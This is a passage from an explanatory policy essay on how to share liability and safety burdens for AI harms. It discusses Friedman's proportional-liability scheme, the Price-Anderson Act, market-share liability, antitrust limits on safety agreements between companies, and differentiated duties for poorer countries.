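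Suppose an accident does $100 billion of damage and the company responsible can pay $30 billion. Four other companies, with risk scores of 50, 30, 18 and 2, split the remaining $70 billion in proportion to their scores, so they owe $35 billion, $21 billion, $12.6 billion and $1.4 billion. Even the smallest bill could bankrupt a company with $500 million in revenue, and the scheme would then need a rule for that shortfall too. Friedman suggests that companies could form mutual insurance pools, as large American law firms do, and charge careful members less.

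The likely problem with Friedman's score is that it would estimate riskiness from inputs such as compute, parameter count and AI revenue. A company can lower these by shrinking but not by improving its safeguards. A small developer that publishes poorly protected model weights would have a low score, while a careful leading developer would have a high one. Weights like Christoph's, which depend on independent evaluations, would reward safety more directly but are harder to calculate.

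Companies might also take more risks if they knew that others would pay. Friedman's main answer is that the others would pay nothing until the responsible company had used up its own money. This could destroy a company whose safety researchers the world still needed, so Friedman also considers having the others start paying at a fixed trigger, with their payments treated as a loan. Any remaining recklessness would give the other companies a stronger reason to watch one another, which is one of the scheme's aims.

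The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is an older American example of shared liability. Under the Act, as later amended, each nuclear plant carries private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the owners of all the large reactors contribute. The maximum contribution is currently about $160 million per reactor, regardless of safety record, and the whole fund is roughly $16 billion. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, a thousand times as much. A fund of that size for AI would therefore cover only a small part of the worst harms that could still lead to a lawsuit.

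Market-share liability lets victims recover damages when they cannot tell which company harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed illnesses after their mothers took DES, a drug that many companies had made to an identical formula. The California Supreme Court held that each manufacturer should pay in proportion to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made the drug the mothers took. Courts could do the same if criminals had used one of several similar open-weight models and nobody could show which. A developer with 5 per cent of the downloads would pay 5 per cent of the damages. This would undercharge a small developer whose model had the fewest safeguards, because criminals would have been most likely to choose that model.

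### Why companies cannot simply agree on shares

Friedman hopes that shared liability would lead companies to negotiate safety standards, but competition law limits what they may agree on. American courts are especially hard on rivals who agree to limit their output or divide a market, because customers then face less choice and higher prices. If four developers agreed to cap the compute each used for training, they would be acting much like a cartel, even if all four wanted to prevent a disaster. Courts treat other kinds of cooperation more leniently, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably pass that test, but suggests an explicit legal exemption to remove any doubt.

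In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Within days, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. A public statement is far weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed document, and the suit may fail. Even so, the suit gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise silence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. That is plausible for sharing research or test results but much less so for dividing up compute.

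The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this question for its *AI & Antitrust*, published in November. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Small developers also have reason to be wary of an exemption. Four leading developers could use one to agree on a safety standard that costs $50 million a year to meet, which would be a negligible expense for them but would put a start-up out of business.

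If governments set the limits, companies can follow them without conspiring with their rivals. Constantin points out that the EU had already written much of what Amodei wanted into law in 2025. A company could also hold back alone and publish its reasons, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next training run.

### Duties that grow with development

Every arrangement so far treats a developer in Kenya and one in California alike if their models are the same size. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) instead applies the climate convention's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" to AI. The conference is an international organisation based in China, and researchers from Beijing and Cambridge led the work. They propose that each country's responsibilities should depend on its level of development, technology and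 existing institutions. Leading developers would assess and govern the risks of frontier models, and the people those models affect would keep the right to supervise them.

The report objects that poorer countries follow rules they had little part in writing. Of the 193 UN members, 118 took part in none of seven recent AI governance initiatives, and only seven countries took part in all of them. The World Internet Conference finds precedents in the climate convention and the World Trade Organization, whose rules treat developing countries more leniently.

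Lighter duties for poor countries are hard to reconcile with another of the report's claims, that a gap in one country's rules can endanger the whole world. This is the weakest-link problem again, since a developer in a poor country could publish the least protected model. Duties can safely differ only in some areas. A poor country could pay less, report less often and receive help with inspections, but still forbid the release of any model that failed a basic test for dangerous abilities.

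To fund this help, the World Internet Conference suggests special AI funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, along with bonds and debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets. It does not say how much each state would pay. It also proposes helping poor countries build computing centres. They have good reasons to want these, partly because the main AI chips cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost rich ones, relative to average incomes. But a government could describe its contribution to a computing centre as its share of the safety burden, even though the money would not be spent on safety.

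The UN already divides its regular budget among nearly all the world's states, mainly by national income, with relief for poorer members, a ceiling of 22 per cent and a floor of 0.001 per cent. If members used the same scale for a $1 billion AI safety fund, the United States would pay $220 million and the smallest contributors $10,000 each. The minister's country, with about half a per cent of the world's income, would owe roughly $5 million. The UN Secretary-General's financing proposals for AI are voluntary, so donors could pay less than their share under this scale, or nothing.
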